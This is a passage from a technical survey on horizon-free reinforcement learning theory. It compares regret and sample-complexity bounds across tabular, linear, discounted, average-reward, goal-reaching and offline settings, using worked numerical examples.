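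The trajectory argument also adapts to pairs that remain rare under every policy. If no policy is likely to visit a pair more than m times in an episode, then about m observations suffice, because a trajectory is unlikely to use more than m of its transitions. The estimated model might still wrongly allow a policy to visit such a pair far more often, so the algorithm scores each policy by its lowest value among all models consistent with the data.

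### From exponential to polynomial

Zhang and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on S in 2022. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √(S⁹A³K), which does not depend on H, even logarithmically. It first collects enough data on each state-action pair to prevent the endless doubling, then switches to ordinary optimistic learning.

Let U be the largest average number of visits to a pair that any policy can achieve in one episode. By Markov's inequality, the learner makes at most KU/δ visits over K episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the first stage produced U/10 visits, the count can then grow by a factor of at most 10K/δ. For K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that factor is ten million and its natural logarithm is about 16. The factor does not depend on H, because U cancels from the ratio even if it is proportional to H.

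To collect this data, the learner again uses one policy to reach a pair and another to keep returning to it. The improvement comes from sharper comparisons between horizons. Reserving roughly the last 1/S of the episode for the second policy lowers the best probability of reaching the pair by a factor of at most S², compared with S^(4S) in the earlier analysis. For the return visits, if all policies start from the pair's state, none can visit the pair more than 6k times as often in kd steps as the best stationary policy does in d steps. With ten states and a twelfth of the episode reserved, this factor is 72. It is far smaller than 10⁸² partly because the bound covers only returns to the starting pair, not arbitrary rewards.

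The learner must also compute a good stationary policy from an estimated model, where a small error could again grow with H. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by measuring errors as ratios. If two models agree on every transition probability to within a factor of e^η, then the values of any stationary policy in the two models agree to within a factor of e^(4Sη), for any number of steps and any nonnegative reward that depends only on the state and action.

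The machine that breaks down with probability 0.001 a day runs for an average of 632 days in a 1,000-day episode. A model with a breakdown probability of 0.0011 gives an average of 607. In an endless episode the averages are 1,000 and 909, and their ratio never exceeds 1.1 for any episode length. The difference between the averages grows with H at first but levels off, because the machine eventually breaks down in both cases.

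Estimating a transition's probability to within a constant factor requires seeing the transition several times, which the algorithm cannot count on if that probability is 1/(KH). It therefore treats transitions it has not seen often enough as leading to an artificial end state. If it can still reach an under-sampled part of the environment according to its model, it explores there first. Otherwise, it can safely plan as if those transitions did not exist. To keep the computation polynomial, it finds its stationary policies by solving discounted problems instead of searching through all A^S stationary policies.

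The data collection takes about √(S⁹A³K) episodes, each of which may yield no reward, and this accounts for the size of the regret bound. With S = 10 and A = 5, the bound is 50,000 times the one-step benchmark of √(SAK).

*Horizon-Free Learning for Markov Decision Processes and Games* (Li and Yang, 2023) reduced the number of episodes to S²A/ε² + S⁹A³/ε. The algorithm first explores without using rewards, which accounts for the S⁹A³/ε term, and then learns optimistically, which accounts for the S²A/ε² term. Because the exploration term now scales with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², the total is a factor of S above the benchmark when ε is very small.

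They also weakened the assumption about rewards, requiring only that the expected total be at most 1 from any state the learner can reach and under any policy. In one of their examples, a player earns 1/2 for each round survived and has an even chance of dying in every round. The expected total never exceeds 1, although a player who survives all H rounds earns H/2. Dividing the rewards by H would bound every possible total, but the result would then depend on the horizon again. Their method also applies to games between two players with opposed interests.

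### A grid for the value functions

In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues reduced the regret to √(SAK) + S⁸A³, up to logarithms of S, A, K and 1/δ. The first term matches the one-step benchmark. To do this, they had to eliminate the factor of min{log H, S} that comes from having H different value functions.

They first observe that these functions never increase as the episode proceeds, because rewards are nonnegative, the environment does not change, and less time remains. If there are ten states and every value is rounded down to a multiple of g = 0.01, each rounded value can drop at most 100 times. The ten values together can drop at most 1,000 times, so the sequence contains at most 1,001 different vectors, however large H is. In general, S states give at most 1 + S/g vectors. A union bound over these vectors contributes log(1 + S/g), which is about 7 in this example.

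Simple rounding, however, can greatly increase the variance. Suppose the next state is worth 0.0101 or 0.0099 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 0.0001. Rounding down turns these values into 0.01 and 0, which raises the standard deviation to 0.005 and multiplies the variance by 2,500. If this happens at each of a million steps, the rounded variances add up to 25, although the law of total variance limits the true sum to 1/4. Rounding can therefore break the variance bound that kept longer episodes from requiring more samples.

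Zhou and colleagues solve this by setting values near the average to zero. For each transition distribution, they compute the average value of the next state and round it down to the grid. Values within 2g of this rounded average become zero. The others are replaced by their rounded distance from the average, shortened by two or three grid steps. In the example above, both values are close to the average, so both become zero and the rounding creates no variance. This method can produce at most 4S/g² vectors across all transition distributions, so a union bound over them still doesn't depend on H.

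The rest of the value function, after subtracting this "cut" part, is not limited to a small set of possible vectors, so its estimation error must be controlled separately for every next state, which adds a factor of S. The remainder's variance is small enough to offset this factor. It is at most the *clipped variance*, which caps each squared deviation from the average at (5g)². Over an entire episode, the expected clipped variances add up to at most 10gS. The algorithm sets g = 1/S², so the sum is at most 10/S, and multiplying by the extra factor of S gives a constant bound of 10.

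The bound on the clipped variance does not follow from the law of total variance. A squared deviation capped at x² is at most x times the absolute deviation, so it is enough to bound the sum of the absolute deviations. In general such a sum can grow with the number of steps: H deviations of size 1/√H have squares that add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to √H. For the optimal values of a time-homogeneous environment, Zhou and colleagues show that the expected sum is at most 2S. They define a quantity for each state s and step h,

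Φ_h(s) = 2 Σ_u min{V*_h(s), V*_h(u)},

where the sum runs over all S states u. It starts at no more than 2S and never becomes negative. At every step it falls, on average, by at least the expected absolute deviation, so the deviations cannot add up to more than 2S.

The bonus that the algorithm adds to an estimated value reflects this division:

b = 3√(Var · L/n) + 5√(S · Var_5g · L/n) + 20S · L/n,

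where Var_5g is the clipped variance, n the number of observations and L = ln(1/δ). The cut vectors appear only in the proof. As in Monotonic Value Propagation, a higher estimate of the next state's value must not lead to a lower estimate for the current one. The cutting makes this difficult to guarantee, because a tiny change can move a value across the 2g boundary and alter the cut vector abruptly. The algorithm therefore plans with 100b instead of b. The extra factor outweighs these jumps, and the estimates stay optimistic.

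### Saving the end of the episode for exploration

The new bonus does not help if the initial data collection still contributes a √(S⁹A³K) term. Zhou and colleagues therefore drop the separate exploration stage. The learner follows an optimistic policy from the first episode and assigns the maximum value of 1 to any pair it has not yet learned. It abandons this policy only when it reaches such a pair, and then spends the rest of the episode collecting data with essentially the 2022 method. It never has to explore parts of the environment that the optimistic policy avoids.

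The agent may reach a state-action pair it has not yet learned so late that too little of the episode remains. The algorithm prevents this by planning for only the first H − H/m steps and keeping the last H/m in reserve. In a time-homogeneous environment, giving up these steps cannot lose much reward, though it could in other environments if much of the reward came at the very end.

The proof compares the best value achievable in H steps with the best achievable in H − 1. The value added by one more step is, on average, at least as large later in the episode as at the start, so summing it over all H steps gives at least H times its initial size. When the same sum is grouped by state, successive differences cancel, so each state contributes at most the best H-step value. With S states, the sum is therefore at most S times the best H-step value, and the extra step adds at most a fraction S/H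 of that value. With ten states and 1,000 steps, this is 1%.

The same argument works for blocks of steps. With S = 10, A = 5 and a million episodes, reserving the last 1/5,657 of each episode adds at most about 0.0035 to the regret per episode. This totals about 3,500, which is less than the benchmark regret of √(SAK) ≈ 7,100. Each pair can trigger only a limited number of exploration episodes, which grows at most logarithmically with K. The regret from exploration therefore moves from the leading term to the burn-in term, S⁸A³.

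### What "asymptotically optimal" means here

The table follows the comparison by Zhou and colleagues and omits logarithms other than log H. The last column gives the number of episodes for S = 10, A = 5 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

| Result | Regret | Episodes to come within ε | Free of H? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic Value Propagation (2020) | √(SAK log H) + S²A log H | (SA/ε² + S²A/ε) log H | No | 140,000 at H = 1,000,000 |
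| Li, Wang and Yang (2021) | – | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | Yes | 10²² if the exponent is S |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | √(S⁹A³K) | S⁹A³/ε² | Yes | 1.25 × 10¹³ |
| Li and Yang (2023) | – | S²A/ε² + S⁹A³/ε | Yes | 1.25 × 10¹² |
| Zhou and colleagues (2026) | √(SAK) + S⁸A³ | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | Yes | 1.25 × 10¹¹ |
| Lower bound | √(SAK) | SA/ε² | Yes | 5,000 |

The 2026 result is asymptotically optimal, meaning that for fixed S and A, its regret grows at the best possible rate as K tends to infinity. But the burn-in term dominates the bound until K is very large. With ten states and five actions, the burn-in term S⁸A³ is 1.25 × 10¹⁰, so the bound is vacuous for the first twelve billion episodes. The leading term, √(50K), exceeds the burn-in term only after about 3 × 10¹⁸ episodes. These figures are only illustrative, because the theorem assumes at least 200 states and eight actions, and a sufficiently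 long horizon. In the smallest case it covers, the burn-in term is about 10²¹, and the leading term exceeds it only after about 10³⁹ episodes.

For any realistic horizon, the older bound with log H is therefore much better. In the ten-state example, its burn-in is 500 log H, which exceeds the new bound's 1.25 × 10¹⁰ only if H has more than ten million digits. The new bound also still contains log K. If H is at most some fixed power of S, A and K, log H is at most a constant times the logarithms that both bounds omit, so removing it gains little. The 2026 theorem settles the case where H is larger than any such power.

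It also leaves open the question of coarse accuracy targets, which Jiang and Agarwal considered the interesting ones. The benchmark term SA/ε² is larger than S⁸A³/ε only when ε is below 1/(S⁷A²), or 4 × 10⁻⁹ in the example. At ε = 0.1, the fully horizon-free bounds do not determine whether a learner needs no more episodes than in a one-step problem or vastly more.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published improvement on the S⁸A³ term. *Closing the Log Gap* (October 2026) removes every logarithm from the regret bound in a related setting. In that setting, transitions and rewards may differ at each step, and regret of order √(H³SAK) is unavoidable. That guarantee, too, holds only for sufficiently large K.

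Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the burn-in can be reduced or eliminated. If it can be eliminated, long episodes are no harder than single decisions in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. If instead every method needs a burn-in of at least S^(1+α)A for some α > 0, long episodes are harder when data are limited. For horizons that are not exponentially long, Monotonic Value Propagation already reduces the burn-in to S²A, up to logarithmic factors, so α could be at most 1 in that range.

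## Which environments make episode length matter again?

The horizon-free guarantees assume that the environment behaves the same way at every step, that the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1, and that the learner can see the current state. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the episode length H if transitions change from step to step, and can grow exponentially in H if the learner cannot see the state. Dropping the limit on total reward mostly changes the units of the loss.

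### A different environment at every step

Suppose the machine's wear rate depends on the day of the episode, because the operator feeds it different material according to a fixed schedule. An episode of 1,000 days then involves 1,000 unknown wear rates and provides at most one observation of each. After n episodes, the learner has n observations per step and can no longer pool them into nH. The law of total variance still limits the average variance per step to about 1/H, so the error at one step is √((1/H)/n), and over H steps the errors add up to

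H · √((1/H)/n) = √(H/n).

This equals the error in the simulation argument, so an accuracy of ε again takes about H/ε² episodes. The error depends on how many different rates there are to learn. If the machine wore at one rate on the first half of the days and at another on the second half, each rate would have nH/2 observations, and the same sum would give an error of √(2/n).

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on episode length. The simplest version of its hard environment has four states. The agent starts in a waiting state, where it may stay until a deadline that is a fixed fraction of H. When it leaves, it enters a decision state, picks one of A actions, and moves to a good or a bad state, where it stays until the episode ends. The two states are normally equally likely, but one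 action at one particular step raises the probability of the good state from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε. Only the good state gives reward, and only after the deadline, so the agent loses no reward by waiting.

Each episode therefore tests one combination of leaving time and action and provides no information about the others. With a deadline of 500 steps and two actions, there are 1,000 combinations, so finding the best one is a bandit problem with 1,000 arms. If transitions were the same at every step, the same action would be better whenever the agent left, and the agent would have only two actions to compare.

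The proof measures how much evidence each visit provides for telling two environments apart. The total evidence is a sum over the places where the environments differ, with each place contributing its expected number of visits multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the transition probabilities there. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.02 per visit. To be 99% sure, the learner needs a total of about 4.5, or roughly 220 visits to each of the 1,000 combinations.

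In the general version, the agent passes through a tree of states before it acts, so it also chooses among a number of leaves proportional to S, which gives on the order of SAH combinations. With total reward at most 1, the lower bounds are SAH/ε² episodes and a regret of √(SAHK). UCB-VI has the same regret on that scale. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) had already sketched a proof of the same regret bound by placing H two-state problems in series, each with its own best action. Domingues and colleagues gave a complete proof using a different construction.

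### Adding a clock to the state

We can make any environment with changing transitions time-homogeneous by including the step number in the state. A worn machine on day 12 is then a different state from a worn machine on day 13, and each state's transition probabilities stay fixed. The horizon-free theorems now apply, but the environment has SH states instead of S, so √(SAK) becomes √(SHAK). This matches the lower bound for changing transitions.

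For the machine over 100 days, the number of states rises from 2 to 200, and the benchmark of SA/ε² episodes rises from 400 to 40,000 at ε = 0.1. Burn-in terms grow faster. The S²A term of Monotonic Value Propagation rises from 8 to 80,000, and the S⁸A³ term in the bound by Zhou and colleagues grows by a factor of H⁸, or 10¹⁶.

A bound without H therefore gets weaker as the number of states grows. Some tasks never return to an earlier state, so they have at least H states even if the state doesn't include the time step. For example, when a language model generates text, the state is the text so far, which gets longer with each token.

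### Units and real difficulty

Domingues and colleagues prove that, when rewards are dense, learning needs at least on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes if transitions change from step to step, and H²SA/ε² if they don't. Dividing all rewards by H removes a factor of H² from both bounds, so only the first still depends on H, and it grows linearly.

The H² is only a matter of units if the target is a fixed share of the maximum reward. For a fixed absolute target, it describes the worst case, in which an early event decides the rest of the episode. The variance of total output over 1,000 days could be as high as 250,000, if the machine either worked every day or never worked, with equal probability. For the machine that wears with probability 0.1 and takes a day to repair, the variance is only about 68. After 100 episodes, predicting output from the estimated wear rate gives an error of about 0.8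 units out of 909, compared with 50 if the variance were 250,000.

The machine is easy to predict because bad luck has only brief consequences. A sound machine is worth about 0.91 units more than a worn one, whether 10 days remain or 1,000.

### A combination lock

One example is a lock that opens only after a secret sequence of H choices, each from A possibilities. The reward is 1 if every choice is right and 0 otherwise, so the total is at most 1.

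If the learner can see whether it is still on the right path, it can find the sequence one choice at a time. With two actions per step, each failed attempt reveals one correct choice, because the other action must be correct. A lock with 30 steps therefore takes at most 30 failed attempts. If the learner sees only the final reward, each failed attempt rules out only one of the 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible sequences.

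*PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) turns this into a formal lower bound. Its environment has only 2H hidden states, one on the right path and one off it at each step, and the observations don't reveal which of the two the learner is in. The correct action sequence earns a final reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and every other sequence earns it with probability 1/2. The learner therefore faces a bandit problem with A^H arms and needs on the order of A^H/ε² trajectories.

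Being able to describe the solution briefly does not help the learner. The class of policies that map each step to an action has A^H members, so log|Π| is only about 21 for the 30-step lock. A list of candidate value functions that includes the true one does not help either, if those functions may depend on the whole history. The learner could make the environment fully observable by treating its history as the state, but the number of histories grows like A^H, so the sample complexity would again depend on the horizon through S, this time exponentially.

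Learning becomes feasible when the current observation is enough to predict future reward. The hidden lock doesn't meet this condition, because step 12 looks the same on and off the right path even though the future reward differs. A robot whose camera images reveal its position does meet it, even if it never sees the same image twice.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm for such problems when transitions are deterministic and a list of N candidate value functions contains the true one. It needs about MA²H⁶ log N/ε³ episodes, where M is the largest number of hidden states at any step, regardless of the number of distinct images. This bound is polynomial in H, not horizon-free, and it is large. With M = A = 2 and ε = 0.1, it falls below the lower bound for the hidden lock only beyond about 38 steps, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

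Visible progress also helps only if the learner can use what it saw in one attempt before starting the next. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (Barnea, Levy and Mansour, 2026) studies many agents that explore copies of one environment in parallel and pool their data after each round. In a lock with visible progress, m agents can uncover only about log m/log A further choices per round, because the number of agents still on the right path falls by a factor of A at every step.

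Learning in ρ rounds provably requires at least about A^((H−1)/ρ)/ρ agents. For two actions and 31 steps, this lower bound is about a billion agents in one round, but only about 340 in each of three rounds. With H rounds, a number of agents polynomial in S, A, H and 1/ε is enough for any environment with finitely many states and actions. The threshold at H concerns how often the learner can adapt, so it does not contradict the results on the total number of episodes. It matters when each round of data collection is slow or expensive.

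### Discounted rewards

Many problems have no fixed last step. A common approach is to discount rewards by a factor γ per step and use 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon in place of H.

In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) determine how many samples such problems require when the learner has a simulator. They analyse the simplest method, which draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and plans as if the estimates were correct. With rewards of up to 1 per step, it needs on the order of SA log(SA/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, where δ is the permitted failure probability. They prove a matching lower bound for methods that decide in advance how many samples to draw for each pair.

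The cube makes the dependence on the horizon look strong for the same reasons as before. Two of the three powers come from rewards that can total 1/(1 − γ), and the third comes from counting single queries instead of episodes. The table gives the number of queries for S = A = 2, without constants and logarithms.

| γ | Effective horizon | Queries for an error of 1 unit | Queries for an error of a tenth of the maximum | The latter, in batches of one effective horizon |
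|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4 million | 40,000 | 400 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4 billion | 400,000 | 400 |

The bound also has no logarithm of the effective horizon, whereas earlier bounds either contained one or covered only small values of ε. Removing the logarithm is difficult because the learner computes its values from the same samples as its transition frequencies, so the errors in the two are correlated. To separate them for one state-action pair, earlier proofs fixed the value of that state at some number u and recomputed the other values without the pair's own samples. They repeated this for every u in a grid that had to become finer as the horizon or the number of samples grew. Zurek and Chen show that the error they need to control can be written as a quantity that always increases with u, so they can bound it at one point on each side of the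 correct u instead of using a grid.

The result establishes how the number of samples grows but doesn't pin down the number itself, because the explicit constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 100 million.

### Average reward per step

If the machine runs indefinitely and the operator cares about its average daily output, there is no horizon and no discount factor. The relevant quantity is then the span of the value function, which is the largest difference in long-run total reward that the starting state can make. For the machine, the span is 0.91, which is the advantage of starting sound instead of worn.

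Zurek and Chen's method needs about SA(span + 1)/ε² queries to come within ε of the best average reward per step, again up to a factor of log(SA/δ). It solves a discounted problem whose discount factor depends on the span, so the learner needs an upper bound on the span. Without one, the learner can plan directly for the average reward, which takes about SAD/ε² queries, where D is the diameter. The diameter is the longest average time needed to get from one state to another under the policy that gets there fastest. The span never exceeds the diameter but can be much smaller. The machine has a diameter of 10, because a sound machine takes ten days on average to wear.

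For ε = 0.01, the two bounds are about 76,000 and 400,000 queries. If each day of repair succeeded with probability only 0.01, the span would be 9.1 and the diameter 100, and the bounds would rise to about 400,000 and 4 million. The bounds don't depend on how long the machine runs, but they do grow with the time it takes to recover from a bad state.

### Reaching a goal

In a stochastic shortest path problem, the agent tries to minimise its total cost, and an episode ends only when it reaches a goal. The length of the episode depends on the agent's choices, and a bad policy may never reach it. Two quantities therefore replace H. B\* is the expected total cost of the best policy from the worst starting state, and T\* is the largest expected number of steps this policy needs from any starting state. If the best policy takes a robot across a site in 10,000 steps and each step costs 0.001, then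 T\* = 10,000 but B\* = 10.

*Stochastic Shortest Path* (Tarbouriech, Du and colleagues, 2021) proves a regret bound of B\*√(SAK) + B\*S²A that depends on T\* only through logarithms, so the number of steps hardly matters if the total cost is small. The leading term matches the lower bound. This exact bound requires the learner to know B\*, but a version without that requirement has the same leading term and a larger burn-in.

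The algorithm adapts Monotonic Value Propagation in two ways. Its model gives every action a small extra probability of reaching the goal, 1/(n + 1) after n observations, so that planning cannot get stuck on a policy that never finishes. It also updates its policy as soon as a visit count doubles, instead of at the end of the episode, because the episode might never end.

The guarantee holds if every step has a positive cost, or if the agent has no way to loop with certainty at zero cost. Otherwise, the learner needs a rough estimate of T\*, so that it can treat every zero-cost step as if it cost about 1/(T\*K). This adds only a constant to the total cost over K episodes.

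*Reaching Goals is Hard* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2022) shows that without such knowledge, the remaining dependence on T\* cannot be removed. Suppose a learner can leave a room through an exit with cost 1, or wait at no cost. In one environment, waiting has no effect, so a learner with finite regret must eventually take this exit in every episode. Let n be a number of waits that the learner is unlikely to exceed over all K episodes. In a second environment, each wait has a 1/n chance of opening another exit with cost 1/2. The chance that n waits open nothing is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is at least 1/4. When that happens, the learner cannot tell the two environments apart, so it takes the exit with cost 1 in every episode and has a total regret of K/2. Therefore, a regret bound that grows like √K and does not depend on T\* cannot hold in both environments.

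Finding one good policy is harder still. Even with a simulator, a learner with no bound on T\* needs on the order of SAB\*³/(c_min ε²) samples in the worst case, where c_min is the smallest cost of a step. Suppose an action costs 0.001 and reaches the goal about once in 10,000 tries, so reaching the goal costs about 10 on average. Estimating that average to within 0.01 requires about a million arrivals at the goal, or about ten billion samples.

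If some steps have zero cost, c_min is zero and there may be no finite number of samples that is enough, because the learner can never rule out that a zero-cost action eventually reaches the goal. Regret can still be finite, because the learner can wait for a while and then change its policy within the same episode. For this reason, regret can't be converted into sample complexity here by picking one of the K policies at random, as it can when episodes have fixed length.

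Without a simulator, the number of samples needed can be exponential in the smaller of B\* and S, even when every step has a positive cost. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent can always go straight to the goal at a fixed cost. For example, a robot might be able to call someone to carry it there. Their algorithm then needs only a polynomial number of samples when c_min is positive, with the same leading term as with a simulator.

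## Do the results hold in large state spaces and with logged data?

The horizon-free bounds still grow with S and A, so they are useless for a robot with a camera, which almost never sees the same image twice. Any method needs at least about SA/ε² episodes in general, so a learner with very many states has to assume that the states resemble each other in some way. The bounds then depend on how much remains unknown under that assumption, instead of on S and A. The argument that the variances of all steps share a fixed total still works, but it needs different estimators and can give much weaker bounds.

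### Mixing known models

In a linear mixture model, the learner has d known transition models, and the true one is a combination of them with unknown weights θ:

P(s′ | s, a) = θ₁P₁(s′ | s, a) + … + θ_dP_d(s′ | s, a).

For example, a warehouse robot might have simulators of a dry, a wet and an icy floor, while the real floor behaves like some mixture of the three. The only unknowns are then the three weights in that mixture, even if there are billions of states.

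Every step depends on the same weights θ, so longer episodes provide more data about them. For a given value function V, the learner can compute the average value of the next state under each of the d models. The true average is the sum of these d numbers weighted by θ. The learner can therefore estimate θ by linear regression, with the d averages as predictors and the value of the state actually reached as the noisy response.

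Ordinary least squares gives every response the same weight. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) identifies this as a source of unnecessary error, because some responses are much noisier than others. Suppose 99 measurements of a quantity have a standard deviation of 0.01 and one has a standard deviation of 0.5. Their plain average is typically off by 0.005. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance reduces the error to 0.001.

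*Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhou and Gu, 2022) gives a horizon-free algorithm based on weighted regression. The weights depend on variances that the learner must estimate. The variance of V is the average of V² minus the square of the average of V, and the average of V² is also linear in θ, so a second regression can estimate it. The weights for that regression depend on the variance of V², which requires a regression on V⁴, and so on. The algorithm runs log₂(3KH) regressions in parallel, or about 25 for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Monotonic Value Propagation uses a similar chain only in its proof.

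The algorithm also gives less weight to an observation if the learner has little data in the direction of its predictors, since one such observation could change the estimate a lot. Earlier methods guarded against this by imposing a fixed minimum on every variance they used. In the one-step version of the problem, that minimum added a term of √(dK) to the regret even when the rewards had no noise.

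Zhou and Gu prove a regret bound of d√K + d², up to logarithms that include log H, and a lower bound of order d√K. With d = 10, an average loss below 0.1 takes roughly 10,000 episodes, however many states there are. Earlier work had proved the same upper bound but gave no polynomial-time algorithm. The bound is more general than those designed for tables, but it is looser when applied to them. A table of S states and A actions is a linear mixture with d = S²A, so for ten states and five actions the leading term is 500√K, compared with about 7√K for tabular methods.

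The assumption is also demanding because someone has to supply the d models, and the learner must be able to average any value function over each model's next states.

### Known features, unknown models

A linear Markov decision process requires less prior knowledge. The learner knows d features φ(s, a) of every state-action pair, and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′).

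Here μ(s′) is an unknown list of d numbers for each possible next state. A million states and ten features give ten million numbers, far too many to estimate.

To plan, however, the learner needs only the average value of the next state. For a fixed value function V, this average is φ(s, a) · w, where w is the sum of μ(s′)V(s′) over all next states and has only d entries. The difficulty is again that there are H different value functions, so the learner must estimate H different vectors w from the same data, whereas in a linear mixture it estimates a single θ for all steps.

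*Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows why weighted regression alone does not solve this. The right weight for an observation depends on the variance of the next state's value, which differs between value functions. In a version of the paper's example, an agent moves at random between two states and has a 0.001 chance per step of moving to a third state, where it receives a reward of 1. In one of the two states, it can also quit and receive a reward of 1/2.

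Early in a very long episode, both states are worth almost 1 because the agent has time to wait, so moving between them creates almost no variance. On the last step, one is worth 1/2 and the other 0, which gives a variance of about 1/16. If we use the last step's value function for all of the roughly 1,000 steps before the escape, the variances add up to about 62. The law of total variance limits the sum to 1/4 only when each step uses its own value function.

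The solution relies on the value functions changing slowly except near the end of the episode. The largest changes from one step to the next add up to at most 2d over the whole episode, and they never shrink as the end approaches. With m steps left, the change is therefore at most about 2d/m. Zhang, Lee and colleagues divide the episode into its first half, the next quarter, the next eighth and so on, which gives 11 segments for H = 1,024. Within a segment, the value functions are similar enough to share one set of weights, based on the largest variance that any of these functions gives an observation.

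The resulting regret bound is d^5.5·√K + d^6.5, up to logarithms that include log H. With ten features, the factor in front of √K is about 316,000, so the bound is vacuous for the first 100 billion episodes. If rewards are at most 1/H per step, older methods have regret of order d√(HK), which is smaller unless H exceeds d⁹, or a billion with ten features. The new algorithm is also impractical to run, because it searches over all transition models consistent with the data. The result shows that the number of episodes needed does not have to grow as a power of H, but it does not provide a better method for realistic horizons.

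### Fitting a model by maximum likelihood

Linear structure is not essential. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, start from any finite list 𝒫 of candidate transition models, which might all be neural networks. Before each episode, the learner computes the log-likelihood of all recorded transitions under each model and keeps the models whose log-likelihood is within 4 log(K|𝒫|/δ) of the best. It then finds the combination of policy and remaining model with the highest predicted value, and runs that policy.

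The theorem assumes that the environment is time-homogeneous, that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, that the learner knows the reward function, and that 𝒫 contains the true model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is then at most a constant times

√(E · L · Σ_k Var_k) + E · L, where L = log(KH|𝒫|/δ) · log(KH).

Var_k is the variance of the total reward under the policy used in episode k. E is the Eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which each pair can still reveal an error in a model that fitted all the earlier ones. In the tabular case, E is at most SA.

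The proof combines two facts. First, the squared Hellinger distances between a surviving model and the truth, summed over all past steps of all episodes, are at most of order log(K|𝒫|/δ), so a longer episode does not raise the total. Second, if two distributions on [0, 1] are close, their averages differ by at most

4√(variance · D) + 5D,

where D is nearly the same as the squared Hellinger distance. Suppose D adds up to 0.01 over an episode and the variances to 1/4, the most that the law of total variance allows. The differences then add up to at most 4√(0.25 × 0.01) + 5 × 0.01 = 0.25, however long the episode is.

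The bound depends on the actual variance, so it improves when outcomes are predictable. If the transitions are deterministic, the regret grows only like a power of log K. However, the theorem does not bound computing time, and searching over all policies and surviving models could be very slow. E also depends on a precision of 1/(KH), so the result is nearly horizon-free only for classes in which E grows slowly as the precision becomes finer.

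The table compares the bounds, omitting constants and most logarithms. The last column gives the smallest K at which each bound falls below K, the largest possible regret, with S = 10, A = 5, d = 10, and E = log|𝒫| = 10.

| Assumption | Regret bound | Polynomial time? | Episodes before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table (Monotonic Value Propagation) | √(SAK) + S²A | Yes | 690 |
| Linear mixture (Zhou and Gu) | d√K + d² | Yes | 260 |
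| Linear features (Zhang, Lee and colleagues) | d^5.5·√K + d^6.5 | No | 100 billion |
| Any finite class (Wang, Zhou and colleagues) | √(E log\|𝒫\| · Σ_k Var_k) + E log\|𝒫\| | Not shown | 160 |

### Weighting trajectories or states

In medicine or education, a learner often cannot experiment and has only records of past decisions, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues identify two difficulties: the records may not cover the relevant situations, and the policy that produced them may differ from the one the learner wants to evaluate.

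Importance weighting is a classic way to correct for that difference. For each recorded trajectory, the learner divides the probability of each action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all steps. It weights each trajectory's total reward by this product and averages the results. The estimate is correct on average, but its variance can grow exponentially with H.

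Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses the first with probability 0.658. The ratio at each step is then 1.316 or 0.684. Its mean is 1 and the mean of its square (its second moment) is 1.1. If the ratios are independent, their product over 100 steps has a second moment of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The median weight is only 0.005, so a few trajectories with very large weights determine the estimate. If every trajectory earns 1, estimating the average return to within 0.1 takes about 1.4 million trajectories at 100 steps and about 19 billion at 200.

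The learner can avoid the product by weighting state-action pairs instead of trajectories. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the expected number of visits times the average reward. The learner therefore only needs to weight each recorded step by the ratio of how often the new policy visits that pair to how often the pair appears in the log.

Return to the machine that wears with probability 0.1 a day, and suppose the logged operator repaired it on only half of the worn days. To evaluate a policy of always repairing, compare how often each kind of day occurs in a long episode:

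| Kind of day | Share of the log | Share under the new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, run | 83.3% | 90.9% | 1.09 |
| Worn, repaired | 8.3% | 9.1% | 1.09 |
| Worn, not repaired | 8.3% | 0% | 0 |

None of these weights grows with H, but a trajectory weight doubles with each repair and becomes zero at the first omission. A 1,000-day log with 91 worn mornings and no omissions would have a weight of 2⁹¹, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷.

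State weights work because the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. If the log did not record wear, days that looked identical would have different prospects, and the weights would be wrong. The log must also contain every state-action pair that the new policy visits, and the learner must estimate the visit frequencies. According to *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021), the first estimators of this kind reduced the exponential dependence on H to a polynomial one, but needed all data to come from a single known policy. Later estimators did not need the data to come from a single policy or the policy to be known.

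### How much the log must cover

Ren and colleagues prove a nearly horizon-free bound for the simplest offline method, which estimates transition probabilities and rewards from logged data and computes the policy's value in the estimated environment. In the tabular setting, this method is equivalent to a form of state weighting. They assume time-homogeneous transitions and a total reward of at most 1.

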